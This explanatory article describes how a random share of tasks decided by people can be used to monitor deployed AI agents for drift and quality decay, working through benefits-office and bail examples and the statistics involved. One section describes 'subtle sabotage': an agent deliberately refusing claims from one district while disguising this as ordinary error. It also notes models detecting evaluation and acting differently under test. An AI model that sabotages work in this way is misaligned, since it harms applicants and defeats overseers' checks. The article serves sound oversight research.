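# Keeping a randomized human-decided holdout to monitor deployed AI systems over time

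## What is a human-decided holdout, and what is it meant to reveal?

A human-decided holdout (holdout for short) is a random share of incoming tasks that people go on deciding without AI help after an organisation has handed the rest to an AI system. The organisation compares the error rates of the two groups for as long as the system runs. The method resembles a clinical trial, in which researchers compare treated patients with untreated ones, and the software industry's practice of keeping a small share of users away from a new feature for months to measure its effect. A monitoring holdout starts at about the point when a clinical trial usually ends, once somebody has decided whether to adopt the treatment, because an AI system that worked well at adoption may not work well a year later.

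### A benefits office with two arms

A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000,000 applications a year and has an AI agent decide 98% of them. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps by itself. This one, built on a large language model, reads the application, looks up income records, and grants or refuses the claim without a person signing off. The other 2%, 20,000 applications a year, are chosen at random and go to caseworkers, who work without the agent and see nothing it has produced. In an average week the caseworkers decide about 385 applications and the agent about 18,850.

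Random assignment is the most important part of the design. When an application arrives, a computer assigns it at random to the AI agent or the caseworkers before anyone has read the file. This creates two groups, called the AI arm and the human arm. Because neither the agent nor the caseworkers can pick their cases, the two arms have, on average, the same case mix, meaning the make-up and difficulty of the applications that arrive in a given period. They have similar shares of self-employed applicants, missing payslips and even complications that nobody thought to record. Without random assignment, an office that automates will usually send the awkward files to people, which makes their error rate look bad for reasons unrelated to their work.

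The office also needs an outcome, meaning a later finding on whether a decision was right. Suppose senior assessors re-examine a random selection of files from each arm a few months later, with full tax records and without knowing which arm each file came from. They mark a decision wrong if it gave money to someone ineligible, refused someone eligible or got the amount wrong. An arm's error rate is the share of its examined decisions that are wrong. The gap is the AI arm's error rate minus the human arm's error rate in the same period. If the agent is wrong in 6% of cases and the caseworkers in 8%, the gap is −2 percentage points, in the agent's favour. Real outcome data are often poorer than this, because a decision can prevent anyone from learning whether it was right, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

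### Why the comparison has to cover the same period

Suppose the agent's error rate rises from 6% one year to 9% the next. Over 980,000 applications a year, that is 29,400 more wrong decisions. The office can tell little about why the rate rose from the AI arm alone, but it can narrow down the cause by comparing that arm with the human one.

| | AI arm | Human arm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 6% | 8% | −2 points |
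| Second year, if caseworkers also err more | 9% | 11% | −2 points |
| Second year, if caseworkers err as before | 9% | 8% | +1 point |

If the caseworkers' error rate has risen from 8% to 11% over the same months, the cases have probably become harder, perhaps because of a confusing new rule on shared housing. If their error rate is still 8% on the same kind of applications, the agent has probably become worse at its job.

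The obvious alternative is to compare the system with its own past performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal test of this kind for predictive models in medicine, though it does not cover language models. The test raises an alarm when the data show that M₀ − M₁ > τ, where M₀ is the system's performance before deployment, M₁ is its performance now and τ is the largest acceptable drop. In the benefits office, accuracy has fallen from 94% to 91%, so with τ at 2 points and good enough data, the alarm goes off in both versions of the second year. The alarm is right that applicants are getting more wrong decisions, but it could lead engineers to look for a fault in an agent that has none. A test on the gap would instead use G₁ − G₀, which is zero in the first version and 3 points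 in the second.

If both error rates rise by 3 points, the gap between them stays the same, but the caseworkers' rate has grown by three-eighths, from 8% to 11%, and the agent's by half, from 6% to 9%. If harder cases multiply error rates instead of adding to them, the agent's rate should have risen only to 8.25%, leaving 0.75 points unexplained. The office should decide whether to compare differences or ratios before it sees the data.

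The error rate in the human arm can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. If experienced caseworkers retire and their replacements make more mistakes, the gap between the two error rates can stay the same while the agent gets worse, so the office has to watch both rates as well as the difference. Because 385 files a week is a small sample, some of the week-to-week change will be due to chance.

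### Drift, quality decay and subtle sabotage

Drift is a change over time in the tasks, or in how their features relate to the right answer, that can make a fixed system less accurate. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three forms, and the benefits office could meet all of them:

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the rule linking inputs to right answers stays put, as when more self-employed people apply.
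- Label shift is a change in how common each right answer is, while eligible applications go on looking like eligible applications. A recession that makes more people eligible could produce it.
- Concept drift is a change in the rule itself. Parliament lowers the income limit, and an application that deserved a grant last year now deserves a refusal.

Many organisations look for drift by running software over the inputs, since that needs no human labour. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) explain in *MLDEMON* why this can fail. When only the relation between inputs and right answers has changed, the inputs look the same as before, so monitoring them won't reveal the fall in accuracy. Someone has to establish the right answers for at least some cases. With a holdout, the office has those answers for both arms. If the caseworkers have learned the new income limit and the agent has not, the gap between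 the arms widens.

That example also shows that cases can become harder for one arm than for the other. If more letters arrived handwritten, the agent might make more mistakes while the caseworkers did not. The gap would then rise even though nobody had changed the agent. The office would still want to know, because sending those cases to people would now produce fewer mistakes.

Quality decay is the broader term for a fall in the quality of the AI system's work, whatever the cause. Drift can cause it, as can a careless edit to the agent's instructions or an update by the underlying model's supplier. Some of these changes don't appear in the organisation's own records. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed an agent that holds live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, the firm logged three updates that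 changed the agent's behaviour, but interview quality also changed materially between those updates. Possible reasons include unlogged configuration changes, a supplier changing the model it serves under the same name, and a shift in who was being interviewed.

Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty in an old evaluation had grown as large as the biggest difference they saw across an update. They call this estimate imprecise because it rests on a few sudden jumps. The overall movement was upward, so this is evidence that a deployed agent's quality changes over time, but not that it tends to decline. An organisation that tests its agent once a year would have missed most of these changes.

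Subtle sabotage is when an AI system deliberately does worse work than it could, in ways that look like ordinary error. In the benefits office, an agent might wrongly refuse some of the claims from one district and justify each refusal with a plausible misreading of a payslip. Tests before deployment may not reveal this. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, note that some models have detected when someone was evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently under test. A holdout draws on live work, so there is no separate test for the agent to recognise. But sabotage, drift and a bad update can all produce the same 3-point rise in the gap, so somebody then has to read files to find out which it was.

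### Four designs that are easily confused

Several other arrangements compare people's work with an AI system's, and writers do not always distinguish them. The table shows how each would work in the benefits office.

| Design | What happens to the applications | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-decided holdout | Caseworkers without AI decide a random share; the agent decides the rest | Does the agent err more or less than unassisted people on the same case mix, and is that changing? |
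| Advice given or withheld | Caseworkers decide everything, but see an AI recommendation only in a random share of cases | Do people decide better with the advice than without it? |
| Shadow decision | The agent and a caseworker both decide the same application; only one decision takes effect | Where do the two disagree, and how often? |
| Random audit | The agent decides, and a person later checks randomly chosen cases | How often does a checker find the agent's finished work to be wrong? |

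The design easiest to mistake for a holdout is a trial that randomizes whether people receive AI advice, because it also has a group of people working alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) presents statistical methods for this design. Chance determines whether the decision maker sees the AI recommendation, and a human makes every final decision. An analyst can use the data to compare people alone, people with AI, and the AI alone. The AI's own decisions are in effect shadow decisions, since the analyst scores them but nobody acted on them. The trial itself, though, compares only people with advice and people without it. A person who overrules a bad recommendation keeps that error out of the results, so a good result for people with advice does not show that the AI could safely decide alone.

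The word "holdout" can also refer to a study of advice. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving a random group of patients without a risk score. Its main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. A high score leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, which prevents some cases, so a new score fitted to those patients would underestimate how dangerous the original warning signs were. Data from patients without a score avoid this bias and can be used to fit the next version. Doctors make the decisions in both groups, and the holdout is meant for retraining the score rather than detecting problems with it, although the same random group could in principle be used for both.

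With shadow decisions, no applicant has to accept a decision from the arm the office trusts less. But a disagreement does not show which decision was right, and a caseworker who knows that a decision will have no effect may take less care over it.

Random audits are the closest substitute for a holdout, and Zhang and Esposito describe a detailed audit. Trainers watched 2,611 recordings of real interviews, in 14 batches, and scored each against a list of criteria such as interruptions, delays and frozen video. One trainer scored alone until late May, when a stricter colleague joined. Their scores on the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The raw scores flattened out after the stricter trainer joined, as if the agent had stopped improving. After adjusting for who did the scoring, Zhang and Esposito found that quality had risen by 0.53 standard deviations over the period.

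A holdout gives some protection against this, provided the same assessors mark files from both arms without knowing which arm each file came from. A stricter assessor then raises the measured error rate in both arms, so much of the effect cancels out when the two rates are compared. A holdout gives less protection against errors that nobody can see in the finished file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that reviewing an AI system's outputs does not reliably catch its mistakes. The benefits office's assessors also work from finished files, so they would have the same problem unless the tax records exposed the error.

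### How common is planned monitoring?

Dolin and colleagues report that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after deployment, and they describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. The 9% comes from an earlier review, *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), which covered the public approval summaries of 692 devices from 1995 to 2023 and found a prospective study for post-market surveillance in 62 of them. Because the review counted only what the summaries contain, some manufacturers may monitor their devices without mentioning it there, and others may have promised a study and never run it. More than three-quarters of the devices were for radiology, so the figure is also a poor guide to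 monitoring in benefits offices or call centres. The review also counted surveillance of any kind, which is much less demanding than a randomized human-decided holdout.

No comparable percentage exists for AI systems in general. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts as well as staff from US federal agencies. They concluded that best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed systems are still "nascent". Participants complained that it was often unclear what to monitor or how, and the report lists barriers that include the difficulty of scaling up human monitoring during a fast rollout. In commercial software, tianpan.co's *The Missing Arm* (2026), a practitioner's blog post that offers no data, argues that product teams test new prompts against old ones but stop testing against no AI at all.

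As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an organisation keeping a standing human-decided holdout alongside a language-model agent, though some may do so privately. The handful of trials made public all have end dates.

Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* summarises the closest example to a human-decided holdout, a 17-day experiment at the Chinese shopping site Taobao in August 2024. In one group, 345 customer service workers handled every chat themselves. In the other, 302 workers supervised a language-model agent that talked to customers directly, and handled the chats that the system classified as unsuitable for the agent. The agent made service faster but not better. The trial differs from a holdout because Taobao randomized workers instead of chats, the supervisors could take over from the agent at any moment, and less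 than 10% of chats were eligible for the agent.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. However, human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups, so the AI only gathered information. The trial's registration, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025), gives an end date in May 2026. Jabarian has since said, in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?*, that the recruitment company now uses "that type of technique" to deploy its own AI. That could mean a permanent human arm, but it could just as well mean a short trial before each new rollout.

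## Why can the system's own records not show whether it is getting worse?

An organisation without a human arm has to judge its AI system mainly from the system's own records of what it decided and what happened next. These records can mislead in two ways. Because of selective labels, some wrong decisions don't show up as wrong, and acting on a prediction can change the outcome being predicted. Most research on both problems predates AI agents and concerns simpler predictive models, often in courts and lending.

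### Decisions that hide their own mistakes

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person goes home or stays in jail until trial. The judge has to guess whether the person would fail if released, meaning miss a court date or commit a new offence. The court has a record of the mistake when a released person fails, but not when the judge jails somebody who would not have failed, because nobody sees what that person would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. The "labels" are the known outcomes, and they are selective because earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe.

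The same thing happens in lending, where a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and in medicine, where doctors know the final diagnosis only for patients they tested. In the benefits office, later tax records might expose a wrongly paid claim, but a wrongly refused applicant may not come back, leaving the office unaware of the error.

A system's own records can make it look better when it is getting worse. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 bail cases a year and judges them less precisely in its second year, while the people arrested stay much the same.

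| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 600 |
| Released and failed | 105 | 84 |
| Failure rate among those released | 15% | 14% |
| Released and did not fail | 595 | 516 |

Both the number of failures and the failure rate have fallen. But per 1,000 cases, the system has prevented 21 failures while also jailing 79 more people who would not have failed if released. If both kinds of mistake count equally, it now makes 58 more mistakes per 1,000 cases.

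The court can't do this subtraction itself because it doesn't know whether the defendants were equally risky in both years. If the police had arrested more dangerous people in the second year, the system could have been right to detain every one of the extra 100, and the records would look the same.

Collecting more records does not help, because as the number of cases grows, the measured error rate approaches the rate among people whose outcome is known, which generally differs from the rate among everybody (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*). Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, connect this problem to the EU's AI Act, which requires "appropriate" accuracy from high-risk systems. A supplier who computes accuracy from observed outcomes alone may overstate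 it.

Retraining can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a toy example, which can be pictured as a lender whose applicants would all repay. Applicants come in two types, and the lender's simple model can raise its score for one type only by lowering its score for the other. At first, the model scores the type that makes up 10% of applicants slightly higher, so the lender accepts only them. Retraining on those loans, all of which were repaid, pushes the model's score for the other 90% as low as its settings allow. The lender's records show a perfect repayment rate throughout. A real model would have more freedom, so the example proves that retraining can go this badly wrong, but not that it usually does.

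### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

The second problem, already seen with the pre-eclampsia score, arises even when every outcome is on record. Suppose a hospital's risk score flags 1,000 patients, of whom 300 would develop a complication without treatment. Doctors treat all 1,000, and the treatment prevents two-thirds of the complications, so only 100 patients develop one. An analyst who compares the predicted 30% with the recorded 10% would conclude that the score overestimates risk, even though it was accurate and the rate was lower because doctors treated the patients.

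Suppose staff shortages delay treatment the following year and 200 of the flagged patients develop the complication. The recorded rate is now 20%, which is closer to the prediction, so the score appears to have become more accurate even though patients did worse.

Computer scientists call this performative prediction. An organisation that keeps retraining on its latest data will, under certain mathematical conditions, arrive at a stable model, meaning that no other model has a lower average loss on the data that arise while the stable model is in use. The main condition is that the population does not react too strongly to a change of model. But as Valdrighi and colleagues explain, the stable model need not be the optimal one, which has the lowest average loss when each model is judged on the data that arise while that model is in use. A different model might lead to better results once people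 had responded to it, and the organisation would not find that out from the data it has. The guarantee of reaching a stable model also assumes that the organisation sees everybody's outcome, which it does not when labels are selective.

A human arm supplies clean data for retraining and also lets the hospital compare complication rates with and without the AI system. This comparison shows whether patients do better when the AI system makes the decisions than when doctors do, which is what the hospital wants to know. It does not show what would have happened without treatment, because doctors in the human arm also treat patients and prevent complications.

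### What differences between judges can reveal

Early attempts to get around selective labels relied on differences in how often judges release people. If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, a defendant jailed by a strict judge could just as easily have gone before a lenient one and been released, and there would then be a record of what they did after release.

Lakkaraju and colleagues turned this into a method called contraction. Suppose the most lenient judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 900, of whom 180 fail. A stricter judge releases 800 of 1,000, and 140 fail. To test an algorithm, the analyst has it rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, then treats the riskiest 100 as jailed. The court already knows how all 900 behaved, so the analyst does not have to guess. If 60 of those 100 failed, 120 failures remain among 800 releases, which is 20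 fewer than under the stricter judge at the same release rate.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the same differences between judges to study bail in New York City. In their simulation, an algorithm could cut crime (including failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Human judges made every decision in the data, so these figures are estimates of what an algorithm could have done. They also depend on the chosen outcome being what matters, and a judge who released a defendant so they could care for a child may have accepted a higher risk on purpose.

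Contraction works only if cases are assigned to judges at random and the judges differ meaningfully in leniency. It can test an algorithm only at release rates up to that of the most lenient judge, and the result is noisy if that judge heard few cases. It also counts as jailed everyone that judge jailed, including people the algorithm might have released. So it tests the algorithm more as an addition to a lenient judge than as a replacement for one.

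Chen and colleagues asked when such data would reveal the failure rate of all defendants, released or not. In the example, the lenient judge's extra 100 releases brought 40 extra failures, a rate of 40%. Their formula applies that rate to everybody with the same recorded features, which is correct only if nothing unrecorded affects both a defendant's risk and how much the choice of judge changes that defendant's chance of release. A 40% rate is impossible here, because at most 280 of the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants (28%) could fail, counting the 180 who did and the 100 in jail. The estimate is too high because judges tend to release the safest people first, so the people they disagree about are riskier than average. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions "overly strong" and derive bounds for when the assumptions fail. In this case, the failure rate lies between 18% and 28%.

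Researchers still use differences between judges to correct for unseen outcomes. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) did this with New York's bail judges in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, and report that their new algorithms were both more accurate and free of the discrimination they measured. But these differences may disappear after automation. If one AI system decides every case by the same rule, there is no other, more lenient decision-maker to release some of the people it detains. A human arm restores a second decision-maker, and random assignment makes the two comparable.

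### How to compare two error rates without knowing either

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* proves, using only subtraction, that when cases are randomly assigned to two deciders, an analyst can calculate the difference between their error rates even though selective labels hide both rates.

Suppose a court sends 1,000 bail cases to each arm. People release 750 defendants, of whom 150 fail. The AI system releases 700, of whom 105 fail. Of the two kinds of error, the court can count missed failures (released people who fail) but not wrongful detentions (jailed people who would not have failed).

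Let N be the number of defendants in each arm who would not fail if released. Nobody knows N, but because the assignment was random, it is the same in both arms apart from chance. Each of these people is either released without failing or wrongfully detained. In the human arm, 600 people were released and did not fail, so N − 600 were wrongfully detained. In the AI arm, 595 were released and did not fail, so N − 595 were wrongfully detained. Subtracting the first number from the second cancels N and leaves an estimated 5 more wrongful detentions in the AI arm.

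| Per 1,000 cases | Human arm | AI arm | AI minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed failures | 150 | 105 | −45 |
| Released without failing | 600 | 595 | −5 |
| Wrongful detentions | N − 600 | N − 595 | +5 |
| All errors | N − 450 | N − 490 | −40 |

With the AI system, missed failures are 4.5 percentage points lower, wrongful detentions are 0.5 points higher and total error is 4.0 points lower. The error rates themselves remain very uncertain. N must be at least 600, because the human arm released that many people who did not fail, and at most 850, because 150 others did fail. The human error rate could therefore be from 15% to 40% and the AI system's from 11% to 36%, but the AI system's is 4.0 points lower for any value of N in that range.

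A court may consider one kind of error worse than the other. If jailing a harmless person is w times as bad as releasing somebody who fails, the weighted difference is −4.5 + 0.5w points. The AI system does better unless the court sets w above nine.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) shows that practitioners can get the same answer from the share of cases released and the share of all cases that were released and then failed, both of which many already record. With equal weights, the gap is twice the difference in the failure share minus the difference in the release share, or 2 × (−4.5) − (−5.0) = −4.0 points.

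The same calculation shows that the system in the earlier example got worse. If the AI arm releases 600 people in the second year and 84 fail, while the human arm's figures stay the same, missed failures are 6.6 points lower than in the human arm but wrongful detentions are 8.4 points higher, so the gap moves from −4.0 to +1.8 points. If the police had instead arrested more dangerous people, there would have been fewer harmless people to release in the human arm as well, and the gap would have moved less or not at all.

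The example has so far ignored chance, which matters a great deal with only 1,000 cases per arm. The 95% margin of error on the gap is about 6.2 points either way, so a difference of 4.0 points could easily be due to chance. If the court could see every outcome and the true error rates were 25% and 21%, the margin would be about 3.7 points. In this example, a fair comparison is still possible with selective labels, but it needs nearly three times as many cases for the same precision.

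### What the result assumes

The court must assign cases at random, with every case having some chance of going to either arm. A 2% holdout meets this requirement as long as nobody can move cases afterwards. If clerks move enough easy cases to the human arm to give it 20 more harmless defendants per 1,000, N no longer cancels and the estimated gap is off by 2 percentage points.

A decision in one case must not affect another case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* used data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges made every decision and saw a risk score in a random half of cases. It kept only the 1,891 first arrests, partly because a judge who has met a defendant before may remember the earlier score. If an AI system decided most cases and detained so many people that the jail filled up, judges in the human arm might start releasing people they would otherwise have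 held.

The assigned arm must also affect the outcome only through the decision. In Dane County, this meant that a defendant should not know whether the judge had seen a score. This is harder to ensure when the AI system decides alone, since defendants may have a right to know who or what decided their case. A defendant who hears that a computer released them might take the court date more or less seriously. Speed could also affect the outcome if the AI system decides within a minute and the judge takes three days.

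"Release" must also mean the same thing in both arms. Dane County judges could add drug tests or stay-away orders to a release, and the analysis left both out. If people attach such conditions and an AI system does not, the comparison mixes the effect of choosing whom to release with the effect of the conditions.

The subtraction works for any two deciders whose decisions take effect, because N is a property of the defendants. The paper develops the result for judges with and without advice, but notes that researchers could add an arm in which the AI decides alone, like the one in a human-decided holdout design.

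It matters that the AI system's decisions take effect, because if they are only shadow decisions, nobody learns how a defendant would have behaved when the judge chose jail and the AI system would have chosen release. The analyst then gets a range instead of a single number. With equal weights and data from one group of judges, D'Amour's version of the formula makes the range twice as wide as the share of such cases. In 9.4% of the cases that Dane County judges decided without the score, the judge set cash bail and the score recommended release without payment, so the range would be almost 19 percentage points wide. Combining data from both groups of judges can narrow the range, but rarely to a single number.

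The theorem also uses a narrow definition of a correct decision, in which a detention is correct if the person would have failed after release. Some people would fail whatever the judge decided, for instance because they can pay the bail, so setting bail for them achieves nothing. Distinguishing them from people whose failures bail would prevent requires stronger assumptions.

### When an organisation cannot randomize

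Some organisations will not be able to randomize, because the law forbids it or nobody is left to do the work by hand. They can still learn something, but they have to replace random assignment with an assumption or accept a range of estimates.

One possible assumption is that experts are right when they all agree. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, applied this assumption to records on 47,305 children from calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decided which reports to investigate, and the county learned whether a child was later removed from home only if a worker had opened an investigation. The researchers trained a model to predict the workers' decisions. When the model predicted a chance of investigation below 5%, they treated the decision not to investigate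 as correct.

In the real data, this made no difference to overall performance, probably because workers were that consistent about very few of the calls they turned away. The researchers also built an artificial version of the data in which workers correctly dismissed many more calls. A model trained only on observed outcomes performed badly on those dismissed calls, but the tests didn't reveal this until the researchers added the calls to the test data. In later simulations, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that a method of this kind gave the best results in every case except its known failure mode.

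Experts can agree because they share a prejudice. Relying on their agreement is also a problem for monitoring, because the record of it stops growing once the AI system takes over and so cannot reflect later changes in the law or in the cases. Assuming that experts are right when they agree is therefore more useful for training a system than for finding out whether it has since got worse.

The more cautious approach is to consider every value the missing outcomes could take. Valdrighi and colleagues retrain a model to minimize a pessimistic estimate of its loss on rejected applicants, based on upper and lower limits for how likely each is to repay. In their lending simulation, the retrained model performed about as well as a model trained on every outcome. However, narrowing the limits requires outside knowledge. Without it, they are 0% and 100%, and the method can guarantee little.

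Liu and colleagues, in a draft from October 2026, apply similar reasoning to the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of algorithms that nobody can improve for one group without making them less accurate for another or less fair between the two. Because of selective labels, an organisation may not know whether its current algorithm is on the frontier. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, the paper's method tests whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put it there. If none would, the method constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. A regulator could use that to show that a better system exists, but an organisation could not use it to learn how often its present system is wrong.

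The method of Liu and colleagues gives exact answers only if outcomes are missing at random, meaning that people whose outcomes are known do not differ from others with the same recorded attributes. This assumption is doubtful when human judges decide, because they notice things that are not in the file, and more believable when an AI system decides from the file alone. But the method also needs some known outcomes for every type of person, and a system that always refuses one type of applicant produces none for that type. The organisation could have the system accept a few of these applicants at random, but that would be another randomized experiment, with different people bearing the risk.

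### Work that nobody can score automatically

Courts and banks at least learn what happened to the people they released or lent to. Organisations don't automatically get such feedback on much of the work that AI agents now do, such as writing a research summary or planning a project. The log records that the agent finished the task, how long it took and perhaps that the user did not complain, but a mistake in the summary may surface a year later or never. The organisation therefore can't calculate an error rate until someone grades the work.

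Good grading takes a lot of work, and easier substitutes can miss a lot. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and judges the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this takes more work than most benchmarks, which are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. The October round covered six models and only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so small differences in the scores mean little.

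*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard in the November round. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 when people graded the work, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. The models also ranked their own output above better human work.

That preference is a problem for any organisation that uses an AI model to grade both arms to save money. Suppose the agent's true error rate is 9% and the human arm's is 8%, but the grader misses a third of the agent's errors and none of the humans'. The agent's measured error rate is then 6%, so it appears 2 points better than the human arm when it is actually 1 point worse.

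If the grader's bias stays the same, the organisation can still see the agent getting worse, though less clearly. When the agent's true error rate rises from 6% to 9%, the measured rate rises from 4% to 6%, so the gap widens by 2 points instead of 3. But the bias may change. If the agent and the grader run on the same model, an update from the supplier can change both on the same day. The agent could make more mistakes while the grader became worse at detecting them, and the measured gap might not move.

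Human graders are safer, but an experienced grader may recognise an agent's style, so hiding which arm produced a written report is harder than hiding which arm made a yes-or-no decision. Putting all the work into one template would help a little. The organisation should also have some old work from both arms regraded from time to time, to check whether the graders' standards have changed.

Grading is better than waiting for outcomes in one respect, because the benefits office's assessors can examine refused claims as easily as granted ones. They can find errors that would otherwise go unrecorded, as long as the office does not limit them to cases where someone complained.

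## How quickly would the comparison detect drift?

Even when the benefits office can grade files from both arms, it has to distinguish a real change in the gap from chance. The detection delay is the time, or the number of tasks, between a real change and the alarm. In a holdout, this delay depends mainly on the human arm, which is so small that its error rate is much noisier than the agent's.

### How many tasks people have to decide

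Suppose both arms make errors at a rate of about p, and the office wants to detect a gap of size d. If humans decide n tasks, their measured error rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The AI arm has 49 times as many tasks, so it adds almost no noise, and the standard error of the gap is about √(p(1 − p)/n).

Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d (80% power). To meet both conditions, d has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Squaring 2.80 gives 7.85, so

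n ≈ 7.85 × p(1 − p) / d²

At an error rate of 10%, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 280 human-decided tasks, and detecting a 1-point gap takes about 7,100. If people decide 2% of the tasks, reaching 7,100 human-decided tasks requires about 350,000 tasks in all.

To detect drift, however, the office has to detect a change in the gap, G₁ − G₀, and both gaps are noisy. If the two periods are equally long, the variance doubles, and so does the number of tasks that people have to decide in each period.

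| Difference to detect | Human-decided tasks, for a gap | All tasks at a 2% share, for a gap | Human-decided tasks per period, for a change in the gap | Length of each period at 385 a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 280 | 14,000 | 570 | 1.5 weeks |
| 3 points | 790 | 39,000 | 1,570 | 4 weeks |
| 2 points | 1,770 | 88,000 | 3,530 | 9 weeks |
| 1 point | 7,100 | 350,000 | 14,100 | 37 weeks |

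A long baseline shortens the time needed to detect drift. If the office has a year of earlier data, with 20,000 human-decided files, it needs only about 820 new ones to detect a 3-point change, and collecting them takes two weeks instead of four.

Monitoring the AI arm alone would detect a change much faster than comparing the two arms, though it can't show the cause. With every decision graded, the office could detect a 1-point rise in the agent's error rate within a week. It could take that rise as a reason to check the human arm before the gap between the arms is conclusive.

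The numbers needed can be higher than those in the table. The table assumes that the office knows the outcomes of far more agent decisions than human ones. That is realistic for a bank, which sees who repays, but less so for an office whose assessors grade files by hand. If they grade equal numbers from each arm, n doubles. Bland's *Allocation ratios in clinical trials* gives the example of a trial that needs 500 people in each of two equal arms. At a ratio of ten to one, the smaller arm still needs 275, and it can never go below 250 however large the other arm becomes. Requiring 90% power, for which Bland's multiplier is 10.5, adds another third.

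The formula also treats tasks as independent, but a caseworker who misreads a new rule will get a whole batch of files wrong. If ten caseworkers share the 385 weekly files, and the correlation between errors in the same person's weekly batch is 0.02, the required sample size rises by about 75%.

### Why testing every month causes false alarms

The formula is for a single test on a date chosen in advance, but a monitor tests repeatedly. If nothing has changed, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The probability of no false alarms in twelve independent monthly tests is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the office has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. With weekly tests, the chance is 93%. If the tests reuse some of the same data, they are not independent, and the risk still grows with each test, but more slowly.

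Many companies have one AI model grade the output of another. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied how to detect changes in the grading model. The paper describes a common practice of retesting a moving window of recent scores at the 5% level each time a new score arrives. On streams of 1,200 items in which nothing changed, this practice raised a false alarm in 75% of streams with one dataset and 67% with another.

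The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned tests. With twelve tests, each runs at about the 0.4% level, and the total chance of a false alarm stays below 5%. But each test then needs about 75% more human-decided tasks for the same power. This method also loses information, because a small rise in one month doesn't count toward the next month's test.

### How a cumulative-sum chart works

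A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries small rises forward. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for industrial inspection, and it is still the basis of much monitoring research. For a holdout, it could work like this:

1. Each week, the office takes the measured gap and subtracts the baseline gap.
2. It subtracts an allowance, usually half the change it wants to detect, so that the total tends to fall when nothing has changed.
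3. It adds the result to a running total. If the total would go below zero, the office sets it to zero, so that months of good performance can't hide a later fall.
4. It raises an alarm when the running total exceeds a fixed value, the control limit.

The running total is Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Gₜ − G₀ − k), where Gₜ is the gap at time t, G₀ is the baseline gap and k is the allowance. The alarm goes off when Sₜ exceeds the control limit, h.

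Suppose the baseline gap is −2 points and the office wants to detect a rise of 3 points, so k is 1.5. It sets h at 3 points. For simplicity, assume the office learns the outcome of every decision within the week. The agent gets worse after week 4.

| Week | Measured gap | Gap minus baseline and allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.6 | −2.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.2 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
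| 4 | −3.1 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.6 | +1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | +0.4 | +0.9 | 2.0 |
| 7 | +0.7 | +1.2 | 3.2 (alarm) |

The last three weeks together are enough to trigger an alarm, though none would be statistically significant alone because chance variation in the weekly gap has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

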